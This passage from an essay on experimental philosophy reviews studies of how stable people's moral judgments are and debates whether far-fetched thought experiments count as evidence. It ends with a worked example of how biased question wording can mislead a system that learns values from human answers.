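| Drinking something bitter instead of sweet | 1.22, towards harsher judgments (57 people) | Close to zero (1,137 people) |
| Solving reasoning puzzles before moral dilemmas | Just significant | 0.14, not significant (729 people) |

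An analysis of 51 experiments on disgust, with 5,102 participants, found an average effect of 0.11, which fell to about zero after a correction for missing studies. Knobe also cites an experiment in which people judged moral dilemmas while watching a stream of numbers and pressing a button whenever a 5 appeared. The extra task made them slower to choose to save more people, but no less likely to do so.

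The evidence on disgust is strong. The result for the reasoning puzzles is weaker, because an effect of 0.14 in a sample of 729 only narrowly misses significance and could easily reflect a small real effect. Knobe summarised his case for other philosophers in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable*, where a reader asked whether it was too soon to make such a general claim. He replied that researchers had pooled the studies of particular effects, such as disgust, but that nobody had yet done so for the phenomenon as a whole.

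A theory of constructed answers also does not clearly predict an effect of disgust, because a bad taste, unlike an earlier story about killing, gives a person no new consideration about whether a stranger acted wrongly. The failed experiments therefore refute the idea that almost anything can sway moral judgments, but they provide little evidence about influences that change which features of a case a person thinks about. The Truetemp results do count against the theory, at least in its simplest form, because the chemist's story should have reminded people what good evidence looks like.

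Knobe accepts that order affects judgments about the lever case, but he stresses that the effect is narrow, since it mostly fails to appear in the footbridge case or the case of the three people pushed to safety. This is a fair correction to anyone who treats the effect as a sign that intuitions in general are unstable. However, order also affects judgments about the loop case and philosophers' views on general principles.

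Knobe's larger point is that people can feel conflicted about a case without their judgments being unstable. For example, someone may feel drawn towards both yes and no when asked whether anyone could have free will in a universe where earlier events completely determine everything that happens. In one international study, 47% of people said that free will was possible in such a universe and 53% said it was not. If the question has a single right answer, about half of them must be wrong. But everyone could still feel the same two pulls, whatever the situation, and Knobe thinks philosophers should study what produces them instead of trying to explain variability that mostly doesn't exist.

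Knobe (2025) later applied this idea to wording in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*. He says that when he reads both versions of the disease problem, the safe option still seems right in one and the gamble in the other, although he knows the right answer must be the same in both. He compares this to a visual illusion that persists even after one learns it is an illusion. On this view, framing effects reveal stable intuitions that contradict each other.

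This seems a plausible description of what someone thinks when she sees both versions. But the instability remains for someone who sees only one version and is trying to work out her view, because her answer depends on which version she happens to see. Critics can therefore accept everything Knobe says about the underlying intuitions and still count this as instability. They can count the shifts on the lever and loop cases as instability for the same reason, even if few other dilemmas shift in the same way.

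They can also object that nearly all of Knobe's evidence compares groups. He counts it as a tension in people's intuitions if one person answers the same question differently on different occasions, but a steady overall pattern can't rule that out. In Ziółkowski's experiments, people's ratings of Truetemp were spread across the whole scale, and the spread looked much the same whatever they had read beforehand. Like an even split in a one-time survey, this doesn't show whether individuals had settled views. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people about Truetemp again.

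## Whether people give the same moral answer twice

Researchers have given the same people the same trolley dilemmas and choices between kidney patients more than once, and in one study up to 20 times. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who had argued that framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable, co-wrote most of this work.

### Six dilemmas, a week apart

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, about six stories in which someone could sacrifice one person to save others. Participants rated each story from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), with 4 for neither. Six to eight days later they rated the stories again, with the characters renamed to make the repetition less obvious. Each participant saw the stories in the same order both times, so a change of order can't explain a change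 in the ratings.

About half the ratings changed. On average, 14% of participants switched from one side of the midpoint to the other. Their ratings moved by an average of 3.6 points, compared with the two-point minimum needed to cross.

How often people switched sides depended on the story. Only 8% switched on whether a surgeon should kill a patient for his organs, and 10% on the footbridge. The highest rate, 20%, was for a story in which someone can flip a switch to send poisonous gas away from five workers and towards one. Order effects follow a similar pattern, changing judgments about the trolley lever more than judgments about the footbridge. The match is imperfect, because 16% switched on whether to cut a fellow hostage's throat.

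The switches seem to have been spread across many people rather than made mostly by a few erratic ones. If everyone had an independent 14% chance of switching on each story, about 60% would switch at least once. In fact, 54% did, and most of them switched on only one story.

Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that judgments about moral dilemmas were roughly as stable as people's agreement with general moral statements. Rehren had expected judgments about dilemmas to be unusually unstable, because dilemmas are hard by design. The stories were also so outlandish that participants were told to "suspend disbelief". The figures for the statements came from other studies, with different scales and delays, so the comparison is only weak evidence that difficulty and strangeness make no difference.

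People may also have changed their ratings for good reasons. A considered change should last, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited everyone back for a third round a week later. Participants who had switched sides between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of switching again, which fits being torn much better than having found a convincing argument. About 16% of participants said that thinking or talking about the stories had changed their mind about at least one, but this group made only 19% of the switches between the first two rounds. Either considered changes were rare, or people are bad at reporting them.

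People could have stable moral views that a questionnaire measures badly, as Achen argued about political opinions. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong accept that their study can't rule this out.

### The same kidney patients, up to twenty times

Boerstler and colleagues recruited 30 people for their first kidney study and 82 for their second. They analysed data only from those who answered at least half of the questions, 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. The same six pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second.

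Three of the repeated pairs were meant to be easy. In one, the first patient would gain 20 years of life instead of 5, had two elderly dependents instead of none, had waited longer and had a healthier weight. The other patient's only advantage was being able to work ten more hours a week. In the second study, average stability was at least 99% on the easy pairs and between 86% and 88% on the three controversial pairs. Only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

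Accidental choices probably explain little of this, because participants in the second study had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. The amount of information doesn't explain it either, because the patients in that easy pair differed on all five features, just like those in the controversial pairs.

These figures look similar to those for the dilemmas, but Boerstler and colleagues measure how often a person gives their usual answer, while Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong count people whose two answers conflict. The average and spread of stability for the kidney pair that split participants 53% to 47% allow a direct comparison. They imply that two answers drawn at random from the same person would conflict about 20% of the time, the same rate as for the gas leak. So a plain choice between two patients can be as unstable as the least stable of the dilemmas.

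Keswani and colleagues ran a larger study with up to five sessions and eight features per patient. From 1,410 participants, they analysed 404 who had completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. People who drop out or fail such checks may well be less consistent, so the figures could understate instability in the general public.

The researchers varied how much the features conflicted. At one extreme, nearly all the features favoured the same patient. In one such pair, patient A would gain 15 years of life and patient B only 10, but B did better on the other seven features. At the other extreme, four features favoured each patient. In between were pairs like this one:

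| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| **Child dependents** | 0 | 3 |
| **Alcoholic drinks per day** | 0 | 1 |
| **Past serious crimes** | 0 | 2 |
| **Weight** | Obese | Normal |

These two patients were otherwise equal. Both would gain ten years and had waited five years, so a participant had to balance three children and a healthier weight against a criminal record and a daily drink.

On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Their answers were most stable for the pair in which nearly everything favoured one patient. The patients in the table differ on four features, fewer than in that pair, yet answers about them were less stable. Stability seems to depend more on whether the features conflict than on how many of them differ.

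### Fitting a rule to each session

Repeated pairs show whether an answer changed but not whether the person's way of deciding did. To study this, both teams fitted a separate statistical model to each session's choices, used the models to predict choices between other pairs, and checked how often the predictions for two sessions agreed. Keswani and colleagues use 10,000 random pairs and correct for agreement by chance:

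model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.7. Low values indicate *model instability*, meaning the rule that best fits a person's choices differs from session to session.

A rule fitted to someone's choices can change even when the person's own rule hasn't. Boerstler and colleagues tested this with an imaginary participant who always follows one fixed rule, such as giving the kidney to whoever has waited longest and using other features only to break ties. In their second study, models fitted to different sessions of this participant agreed on only 89% of pairs, because 60 choices aren't enough to identify the rule exactly. Models fitted to different sessions of real participants agreed on 80%.

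Boerstler and colleagues take the nine-point gap as evidence that people change their decision-making model between sessions. The gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the imaginary participant never made a random error. Someone with fixed priorities who sometimes wavers on close pairs would also score below 89%. A fairer baseline would give the imaginary participant the same rate of random error as real people.

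The researchers were also surprised that models of different people agreed on 73% of pairs, only about six points less than models of the same person on different days. But they fitted the models of different people to all of each person's sessions, and the extra data probably made those models more accurate and raised their agreement. The true gap between same-person and different-person agreement is therefore probably larger than this comparison suggests.

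Agreement between a person's models fell as the time between sessions grew, which is a better sign of real change. By the reasoning Converse applied to political opinions, steady noise would lower agreement equally whether two sessions were two days apart or eight. But Keswani and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.12 between agreement and the time between sessions, so there was little drift over the week or two that the study lasted.

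### Close pairs, many features and slow answers

Keswani and colleagues found that answers were less stable when a pair of patients lay close to the participant's own *decision boundary*, where her estimated scores for the two patients are equal. Answers were also less stable among people who seemed to use more features and among people who took longer to answer.

The result about closeness could be partly circular. If a person's other choices are noisy, the weights estimated from them shrink towards zero, which makes every pair look close for that person. Boerstler and colleagues avoided this by rescaling each person's weights to the same overall size. On controversial pairs they still found a rank correlation of 0.54 between stability and the gap in scores, so the link with closeness is probably real.

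The result about features is less secure. Someone who tossed a coin for every pair would seem to give a little weight to all eight features, because chance would produce a small pattern for each. Some people who appear to weigh many features may just be answering erratically.

In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, participants took longer when they answered against their usual choice on all three controversial pairs. On the pair that split participants almost evenly, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual answer. Closeness could cause both the delay and the change of answer, since a close pair gives a person reason to hesitate and also makes her more likely to choose differently next time. The result therefore doesn't show that thinking longer makes people less consistent.

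Keswani and colleagues still find the link with response time after accounting for difficulty. But their measure of difficulty assumes that people simply add up weighted features, and any closeness between options that it misses could still slow people down. To find out whether deliberation itself has an effect, researchers would have to make a randomly chosen half of the participants take longer. Boerstler and colleagues say they have no causal evidence, but their results do count against the simple explanation that people change their answers because they rush.

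### Fatigue, a simpler rule or a change of mind

Keswani and colleagues then split participants at the median on each kind of stability. Most were either stable on both (147) or unstable on both (153). Another 49 had stable answers but unstable models, and 55 had unstable answers but stable models.

In the two groups with stable answers, people relied more on their most important feature as the sessions went on. This could be because they got tired or because they saw more clearly what mattered to them. Tiredness isn't a very good explanation, because the sessions took only about 22 minutes and were nearly two days apart, but boredom with the task could build up across sessions.

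One result weakly suggests that people did not fully endorse their simpler rules. Participants who completed all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. In the groups with stable answers, these ratings matched people's choices less well than other participants' ratings did, probably because people in the stable groups named more features than they used. Someone who had decided that only years of life matter would presumably not report that dependents influenced her too. But the difference between groups was only borderline significant, and people often don't know what influenced them.

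The participants who were unstable on both measures changed the most in how they weighed the features against each other. Keswani and colleagues report that this change grew over the sessions, with a correlation of 0.74. But their measure adds up the changes from each session to the next, so it can never fall. A person who swung back and forth between two rules would score as high as one who moved steadily towards a new moral view. Comparing each person's first session with their last would help to tell these cases apart.

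The repeats within each session could also give a rough estimate of the noise, because a person who gives two different answers within 22 minutes has probably not changed their moral views. Any extra change between sessions would then need another explanation. Keswani and colleagues showed each repeated pair twice per session, but they combine all the repeats in one figure.

They also trained AI models to predict participants' choices. A small neural network trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was 5 points. Some of the extra error is unavoidable, because even a perfect model of a person who gives her usual answer 80% of the time will be wrong on a fifth of her answers.

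Errors also grew with time, which noise doesn't explain. When the researchers trained a network on one session and tested it on later ones, its errors for the most unstable group rose significantly as the sessions got further from the training session in three cases out of four. These people's choices were apparently drifting, but we can't tell from the error rates whether they were putting in less effort or had changed their moral views.

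### Hesitation in people's own words

Interviews can reveal reasons that a list of choices misses. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues asked 20 Americans to explain how they would allocate kidneys. Two of the pairs of patients came from Boerstler and colleagues' study, including the pair that had split its participants almost evenly. That pair also split the interviewees, 12 to 8.

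One participant called this pair of patients "really difficult" and, "in a spot of indecisiveness", chose the one who would gain more years. Another felt that the positives and negatives cancelled out and chose the other patient for having waited longer. A third chose a patient and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." The first two each used a single feature to settle a choice that seemed balanced. The same person might use one of these tiebreakers today and the other next week, but nobody interviewed the participants again to check.

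Six of the 20 participants expressed uncertainty about their judgments. Four changed their minds during the interview about whether a feature was relevant. One had said that the hours a patient could work shouldn't matter, then began to see them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. This participant seems to have had a reason for the change, but it could look inconsistent in a record of choices. The interview may also have caused the change, since the participant might never have thought of quality of life without having to explain the choice aloud.

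Some participants wanted more information and said it might change their decision. For instance, two thought a patient's dependents should count only if they were young, but the descriptions didn't give the dependents' ages. A person who imagines toddlers in one session and teenagers in the next would be judging two different cases, so she could give different answers to the same description without any change in her values.

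## Whether far-fetched cases should count as evidence

Some philosophers have concluded from the experiments on wording and order that their colleagues should stop testing theories against imaginary cases, or at least against most of them. Applied to far-fetched cases, the argument runs:

1. People's judgments about far-fetched cases vary with irrelevant factors, such as wording and order.
2. Judgments that vary in this way are unreliable.
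3. Unreliable judgments should not serve as evidence.
4. So judgments about far-fetched cases should not serve as evidence.

This goes further than Sinnott-Armstrong, who asked only that people support such intuitions with an inference.

If far-fetched cases did not count as evidence, philosophers would lose a way of testing theories. Malmgren (2011) describes how they compare what a theory implies must be so with their verdicts on an imaginary case, and treat a conflict as strong evidence against the theory. Suppose a theory implies that anyone with all of a traveller's memories is that traveller. In the teleporter case, which Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the copy on Mars has all the traveller's memories, so a philosopher who judges that the copy is a different person has a counterexample. But if she would have judged otherwise after reading another story first,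 it is fair to ask how strong her evidence is.

### Three features that may disturb judgment

The philosopher Edouard Machery developed a detailed version of the argument in his 2017 book, *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*. He concludes that philosophers "ought to suspend judgment" about a case unless they know that it elicits reliable judgments (quoted in Strohminger's review of the book).

According to Cappelen's *Experimental Philosophy Without Intuitions*, Machery thinks a verdict on an imaginary case is an ordinary judgment, like the judgment that a neighbour knows when the next bus comes, rather than the product of a special faculty of intuition. But he also thinks ordinary judgments are mostly reliable, so he has to explain why verdicts on philosophical cases would be less reliable. He says these cases tend to have features that disturb judgment. *Are Gettier cases disturbing?*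 (Hawke and Schoonen, 2020) calls these features unusualness, atypicality and entanglement.

A case is *unusual* if ordinary life gives people no practice with situations like it. For example, nobody has ever had to decide who owns a flat after a machine duplicated its owner. A case is *atypical* if it separates properties that normally go together. A person's body and memories ordinarily stay together, so people can use either as a sign of who she is. The rule that someone with the same memories is the same person works well until a machine copies the memories. *Entanglement* means that irrelevant details of the story influence the judgment. Someone who reads that the traveller "arrives on Mars" may answer differently from someone who reads that a machine "builds a replica there", though both phrases could describe the same machine.

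Machery thinks philosophers can't easily avoid far-fetched cases. Rival theories often agree about ordinary situations, so philosophers need odd cases to tell the theories apart, just as testing the tank network required a picture of a tank under cloud.

Machery also uses these features to draw conclusions about untested cases. Experimenters did not choose their cases at random, so their results may not represent thought experiments in general. In a reply to critics, Machery says he solves this problem by identifying what causes the effects and generalising to all cases with the same features. His argument therefore depends on having identified the causes correctly.

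He also counts differences between demographic groups as a sign of unreliability. In *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, Stich and Machery (2021) accused Knobe of cherry-picking 30 studies to show that such differences are rare, and compiled a list of studies that found them. Their dispute concerns disagreement between groups rather than instability.

Cappelen objects that unusual cases can be easy to judge. Suppose a room contains two pink elephants, one orange and one grey, and seven more orange ones walk in. Nobody has seen an orange elephant, but anyone can work out that the room now contains eight orange elephants. In reply to an earlier version of this objection, Machery said that an elephant's colour is not "germane" to counting. Cappelen points out that the question is about orange elephants, and that Machery never explains what "germane" means.

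Machery could say that a strange element is relevant if the reader has to assess it to reach a verdict. A reader who condemns a torturing demon only has to assess the torture, which is familiar, whereas a reader of the teleporter story has to assess the copying. This distinction seems reasonable, but it means many far-fetched cases are harmless, and critics have to check which part of each story is strange.

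Hawke and Schoonen raise a similar objection with a more realistic story. Paul's wife, Mary Jones, is late home from work. He phones a hospital and learns that it has admitted a Mary Jones after a car crash. That patient is a different woman, but Paul's wife is in another hospital after a heart attack. His belief that his wife is in hospital is true, and he has a good reason for it, but most people say he doesn't know it. Philosophers call this a *Gettier case*, after Edmund Gettier, who used such stories in 1963 to argue that a justified true belief is not always knowledge.

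Paul's story is unusual and separates things that normally go together. Yet when Machery and his colleagues surveyed over 2,000 people in 23 countries, between 70% and 90% in each country said that Paul does not know his wife is in hospital. Hawke and Schoonen explain this by dividing the story into two ordinary parts. A phone call about the wrong Mary Jones can't give Paul knowledge about his wife, wherever she is. And if his wife is in another hospital, it is true that she is in hospital. A reader can judge the two parts separately and combine the answers.

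This method works less well on the teleporter. If the machine fails to make a copy and the traveller walks out of it on Earth, she is clearly still herself. If it makes the copy and destroys the original, some people would say she has travelled to Mars. Someone who holds both views faces a conflict if the machine makes the copy but leaves the original unharmed, because the traveller can't be two people. Hawke and Schoonen's defence is persuasive in Paul's case but helps little with the teleporter. They also accept a restricted version of Machery's argument, which applies only to especially ambitious claims about what is possible or necessary.

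### Detecting and correcting errors

The second premise requires a standard for when variation makes a judgment unreliable. According to Hawke and Schoonen, Machery's test is whether the answers, averaged over the different conditions, are close to an even split. If 100% of one group and 70% of another say yes, the gap is large, but an average of 85% still say yes. With figures of 52% and 48%, the gap is small, but about half the people must be wrong if the question has a single correct answer.

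In the second example, the unreliability comes almost entirely from disagreement rather than from the difference between conditions. The judgments would be just as unreliable if nobody ever changed their answer. Machery's test is therefore a sensible measure of how often people are wrong, but instability adds little to the result.

Strohminger also points out that Machery relies on his own judgment about when an influence is too large. This is arguably a judgment about a case, so his conclusion might require him to suspend it. He could avoid this by counting only examples as cases. But she thinks his argument would then threaten much less of philosophy, because many influential works hardly depend on examples.

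In 2007, Jonathan Weinberg proposed a different standard. *Some hope for intuitions* (2010), a reply to him, summarises his view as being that we can detect and correct the errors of trustworthy sources such as perception and memory, but not those of philosophical intuitions. Someone who misreads a station clock can walk closer or look at her phone, but someone who is wrong about which woman is the traveller has nothing similar to check. Asking the women wouldn't help, because each would insist that she is the traveller whichever theory of identity was true.

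This standard explains why one might distrust intuitions but not eyesight, though both are sometimes wrong. Weinberg's later paper, *Experimental Philosophy, Noisy Intuitions, and Messy Inferences* (2016), uses two imaginary devices to show that knowing how reliable a source is isn't enough to decide whether to trust it. The first device tells acids from bases and is right only 51% of the time. If its errors are independent and favour neither answer, a chemist can test the same sample repeatedly and accept the majority answer. After about 6,800 readings, that answer would be right about 95% of the time.

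The second device is right 95% of the time, but it always repeats its first reading of a sample, so testing again is useless. Suppose a chemist uses it on fifteen samples to choose between theories, one for each possible combination of acids and bases, all equally likely beforehand. The probability that the theory matching every reading is true is

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

With five samples, it would be about 0.77. Weinberg thinks philosophers are in this position. Their intuitions may be quite reliable and may have ruled out many theories, but can't settle which of the remaining theories is true.

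The first device shows that the third premise is false, because a source that is barely better than chance can still provide evidence. A better premise would be that unreliable judgments deserve little weight. If someone is undecided between two answers, a judgment that is right 60% of the time should raise her confidence in one of them only to 60%. But averaging many answers won't remove an order effect. If reading the footbridge case first leads most people to the wrong answer about the lever case, asking more people in that order will make that answer look more certain.

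*Some hope for intuitions* replies that a source can provide evidence even if we can't detect and correct its errors, and that intuitions come close to meeting Weinberg's standard anyway if they are reliable. People have some ways to check their intuitions. A philosopher who gives different verdicts on two stories can look for a relevant difference between them, and if she finds none, she knows that one verdict is wrong but not which one.

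Experiments might show that one of the opposing pulls Knobe describes comes from a particular error, which would give someone who feels both a reason to discount it. Knobe takes no position on whether such arguments work. Weinberg argues in *The Methodological Necessity of Experimental Philosophy* that philosophers need scientific methods to find and correct their errors, but he does not think they must certify every intuition before using it.

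### Missing background and real-world lessons

Philosophers criticised far-fetched cases well before these experiments. In *Real People* (1988), Kathleen Wilkes argued that thought experiments about personal identity leave too much of the background undescribed. A scientist says what she holds constant in an experiment, but a story about people who split in two like amoebas typically leaves out how often they split, whether they can predict it, and what has happened to marriage and property.

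The teleporter story has similar gaps. If a single machine malfunctions once, the two women live under laws and customs that assume each person has one body. If commuters leave copies behind every morning, courts and families will have worked out how to treat them, and people might understand "the same person" differently. A reader has to fill in the background herself, and her answer may change if she imagines it differently next week, just as it may if she imagines different ages for the kidney patients' dependents. Describing more of the background could help, but each new detail might also distract her from the question.

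Jonathan Dancy raises a different problem in *The Role of Imaginary Cases in Ethics* (1985). Even if someone has judged an imaginary case correctly, it is unclear what follows for real ones. Dancy first asks what kind of duty the imaginary case establishes. W. D. Ross distinguished a *prima facie duty*, which other considerations can outweigh, from a duty proper, which is what a person ought to do all things considered. Suppose we judge that the copy on Mars should repay a loan the traveller took out before the scan. This might show that having someone's memories gives a person some reason to pay her debts, or that having them is enough to make repayment a duty proper.

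Dancy then argues that a second case need not get the same verdict as the first, even if it shares every feature that explained that verdict. The real case will also differ in other ways, and one of these differences might matter. A real patient with severe amnesia has lost most of her memories, but our verdict on the copy doesn't show that she owes nothing on her loan. Dancy concludes that it is "hopeless" to extract a principle from an imaginary case and apply it to a real one. This objection would apply even if everyone always gave the same answer about the teleporter.

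*How to use imaginary cases in normative theory* (2022) compares such criticisms to two problems with experiments. An experiment lacks *internal validity* if something other than the factor under study produced the result, and *external validity* if the result doesn't hold outside the experiment. Wilkes's objection is roughly about the first problem and Dancy's about the second. The paper accepts that imaginary cases can have both problems but denies that this is a decisive reason to stop using them, since scientists respond to the same problems by designing better experiments.

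If some imaginary cases are acceptable, there is still the question Jakob Elster asked in the title of *How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?* (2011). One worry is that moral principles are meant for our world and needn't give sensible answers in others. Another is that people can't judge what would be right in a world very unlike their own. The first concerns whether a correct verdict would be relevant, and the second whether anyone can reach it. Unstable answers bear mainly on the second.

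*Experiment THIS!*, an essay on libertarianism and thought experiments, quotes Parfit's distinction between "deeply impossible" cases, which contravene the laws of nature, and "merely technically" impossible ones. The teleporter is probably only technically impossible, unless the copy has to match the original down to its exact quantum state. But Parfit did not rule out even deeply impossible cases. He said that whether impossibility matters depends on what we are trying to show, and mentioned that Einstein had asked what he would see if he travelled beside a beam of light.

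### Defences of imaginary cases

The moral philosopher Frances Kamm uses invented cases to isolate one factor at a time. To find out whether distance affects the duty to help, she compares two drowning children. A passer-by can save the nearby child at the cost of a $500 suit. He can save the distant one by putting $500 into a machine that will scoop the child out. The cost and the chance of success are equal, so any difference in duty should be due to distance. Real requests for overseas aid also differ from nearby rescues in how many other people could help and whether the money will work.

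A contributor to AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers answer readers' questions, defends Kamm's case because it places an unlikely machine in our familiar world. Even someone who thinks morality applies only to life as we know it can therefore learn from the case. On this view, a story about a single faulty teleporter would be easier to defend than one about a society of copies.

Parfit also used the teleporter to isolate a factor. The machine separates memories from bodies so that readers can ask which matters to survival. Machery calls this separation a disturbing feature, but for Parfit it is the purpose of the case.

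Critics can reply that changing one factor in a story does not ensure that readers respond to that factor alone. A reader may distrust the scoop or imagine that the copying hurts. Dancy's objection also applies, because a factor might matter differently when other factors are present.

Parfit thought imaginary cases reveal what we believe about our own survival, and he argued that many of these beliefs are false. Unstable reactions are less of a problem for this use of the teleporter case than they would be if he simply treated readers' first reactions as true. If people change their answers when the story changes, that may tell us something about the beliefs they started with. It would still be a mistake to attribute a settled belief to someone who made up an answer on the spot.

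Timothy Williamson's defence, in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), is that people judge imaginary cases with the same abilities they use every day. Hawke and Schoonen set out his account of the reasoning about Paul in four steps:

1. The situation in the story could happen.
2. If it did, someone would have a justified true belief without knowledge.
3. So someone could have a justified true belief without knowledge.
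4. So knowledge is not the same thing as justified true belief.

The second step requires the kind of imagination people use to work out what would have happened if they had missed a train. If we rejected philosophers' imaginary cases because we distrusted this ability in general, we would also have to give up a great many everyday judgments.

The critics answer that an ability can be reliable in some conditions and unreliable in others. A person who judges distances well indoors may be badly wrong in a desert, but that is no reason to distrust her judgment indoors. Williamson accepts a version of this point, writing that "extra caution may be called for" when we evaluate "far-out" possibilities. The teleporter case is less secure than Paul's story at both of the first two steps, because a teleporter may not be possible and nobody has any experience of what would follow. Williamson's defence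 therefore works much better for imaginary cases in general than for far-fetched ones.

Cappelen's main defence, in *Philosophy without Intuitions* (2012), is that philosophers don't rely on intuitions about cases at all. They give arguments, which their readers assess. In his response to Machery, he adds that philosophers think slowly and revise their claims many times, so studies of quick judgments don't test how philosophers work. *A Moderate Defence of the Use of Thought Experiments in Applied Ethics* (2011) similarly judges the use of a thought experiment mainly by the argument around it, not by how possible the case is.

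Machery agrees that philosophers don't need intuitions but thinks they still depend on judgments about what is true in each case, which is enough for his argument. Critics can also cite Brian Weatherson's observation, quoted by Weinberg, that Robert Shope's survey of theories of knowledge contains dozens of examples of philosophers abandoning an interesting theory because it clashed with intuition about a particular case. Cappelen seems right about Parfit, who gave long arguments for his conclusions, but Cappelen is less convincing about theories of knowledge.

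### Are the unstable cases strange or just close?

The first premise is that judgments about far-fetched cases vary, but the evidence for it is uneven. The order of stories affects judgments about the trolley lever but has little effect on judgments about Truetemp. *Reliability of Moral Decision Making* reports that different framings of the trolley dilemma made no significant difference to the choices of 1,040 people. Even where judgments vary, the cause may be that the case is evenly balanced rather than far-fetched. For many people the teleporter case is both, but people also waver when choosing between two similar kidney patients, an ordinary but evenly balanced case.

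The cause of the instability matters for Machery's argument because he uses the features of new cases to decide whether the argument applies to them. If people waver because a case is close, he will reject far-fetched cases that people judge consistently, such as the torturing demon, and overlook familiar cases on which they waver. One could reply that the kidney pair is also atypical, since it separates things that usually go together, such as the longest wait and the most years gained, but atypicality would then be so common that the argument would threaten everyday judgment too.

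There is some evidence that everyday judgments are stable. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) used 25 scenarios about breaking rules and varied whether people judged each case before or after answering questions that made them think closely about it. The order made no significant difference in any scenario. But this can't be compared directly with the trolley results, where people first read a different case rather than answering questions about the same one.

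Another result counts against unusualness as the cause. Machery defines an unusual situation as one that people rarely encounter "in our experience or from description". If so, people who have often read about trolley cases should find them less unusual and judge them more consistently. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that order and framing effects were no smaller among participants who were already familiar with the trolley problem. One possible explanation is that a case can remain a close call even after people become familiar with it.

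To separate the two explanations, researchers need cases that vary in strangeness and closeness independently. Körner and Deutsch (2022), in *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life*, show that such cases exist. They wrote 38 dilemmas based on historical events and compared them with 15 standard ones of the trolley type. In their first study, 545 German-speaking participants, mainly students, rated dilemmas from 1 to 7 for absurdness and for how difficult they were to judge. Across the 53 dilemmas, the two ratings had a correlation of only −0.02. The following examples show all four combinations, with the average rating for absurdness first and difficulty second:

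| | Easier to judge | Harder to judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Less absurd** | A state's policy on assisted suicide (1.85, 3.24) | The Mare Nostrum sea-rescue operation (2.47, 4.86) |
| **More absurd** | Footbridge (5.90, 3.41) | Fumes (5.02, 4.86) |

In the study that repeated six dilemmas after a week, people switched sides least often on the organ surgeon and the footbridge, and most often on the poisonous gas. Körner and Deutsch's participants found the surgeon easiest to judge (2.88), then the footbridge. They found the Fumes dilemma, which sounds similar to the poisonous gas one, hardest. But they rated the footbridge the most absurd of all 53 dilemmas. In this comparison, instability goes with difficulty and not with absurdness. This is a hint at best, because the comparison involves only three dilemmas, different participants and probably different wordings.

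Difficulty is also an imperfect measure of closeness. A decision can feel difficult because it is upsetting, even when a person has no doubt about the answer. Dilemmas that participants rated as harder tended to be more emotionally arousing, with a correlation of 0.59.

A better experiment would measure how close the choice is for each participant and ask about the same cases several times. Researchers could keep the kidney patients' waiting times, dependents and expected years of life the same and change only the setting. In one version, a hospital has one kidney to give, and in the other, a visiting spacecraft has left one dose of a cure. They could estimate how much weight each participant gives these factors separately in the two settings, to check that the choice was equally close in both.

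If answers were equally stable in both settings, however close the choice, the strange setting would have made no difference. If answers about the spacecraft were less stable even when the choice was clear, the first premise would gain support. Strangeness might also matter only for close choices, by making people who are already torn waver more. If 20% of people contradicted themselves on a close kidney choice and 25% did so on the spacecraft version, researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group, each answering twice, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

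The spacecraft case would test only whether a strange setting makes people waver. The teleporter also changes what a person has to consider, so there may be no ordinary case with the same considerations. Researchers would have to use many far-fetched cases, some clear and some close calls, and estimate how close each case is for a person from that person's answers to related cases. Those estimates may be unstable too if the person has no settled way of weighing memories against bodies.

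Some recent studies have varied or measured how realistic a dilemma seems. *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* used two versions of a dilemma in which a doctor could take one patient's oxygen or antibiotics to save five others. Participants judged how appropriate this was and whether they would do it. *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas* asked people how likely such dilemmas were to happen and whether the sacrifice would really save the five. Körner and Deutsch's first study collected one judgment per person for each of its 53 dilemmas. Repeating the dilemmas with the same people a week or two later would be an easy first test of whether absurdness predicts a change of answer once difficulty is taken into account.

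## What unstable answers do to a system that learns values

A system that learns values from people's answers can handle a lot of random variation in those answers, but it does badly when something pushes many of them in the same direction. The answers alone often don't show which has happened.

### Two rules and one question

In the earlier example, a person's choices about kidney patients fit both "save the most years of life" and "take whoever has waited longest". The system asks her whether a kidney should go to patient A, who would gain more years than patient B but has not waited as long. "Yes" favours the first rule and "no" favours the second.

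To learn from the answer, the system needs an assumption about how often people answer against their own rule. Say it assumes that this happens 15% of the time, independently on each occasion. Each "yes" then multiplies the odds on the first rule by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and each "no" divides them by the same amount:

odds on the first rule = (0.85 / 0.15)^(number of yeses − number of noes)

One "yes" raises the probability of the first rule from 0.5 to 0.85, and three in a row raise it to about 0.995. If the assumption is right, the system only has to ask a few times.

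Now suppose the wording alone produces "yes" 70% of the time, whichever rule the person follows. Perhaps the question mentions the years of life that A would lose and leaves out B's years of waiting. The system collects ten answers, and seven are "yes". These answers carry no information about the rule, because they were equally likely under both, so the probability should stay at 0.5. But the system counts four more yeses than noes and calculates odds of about 1,000 to 1. With seventy yeses in a hundred answers, the odds rise to about 10³⁰ to 1.

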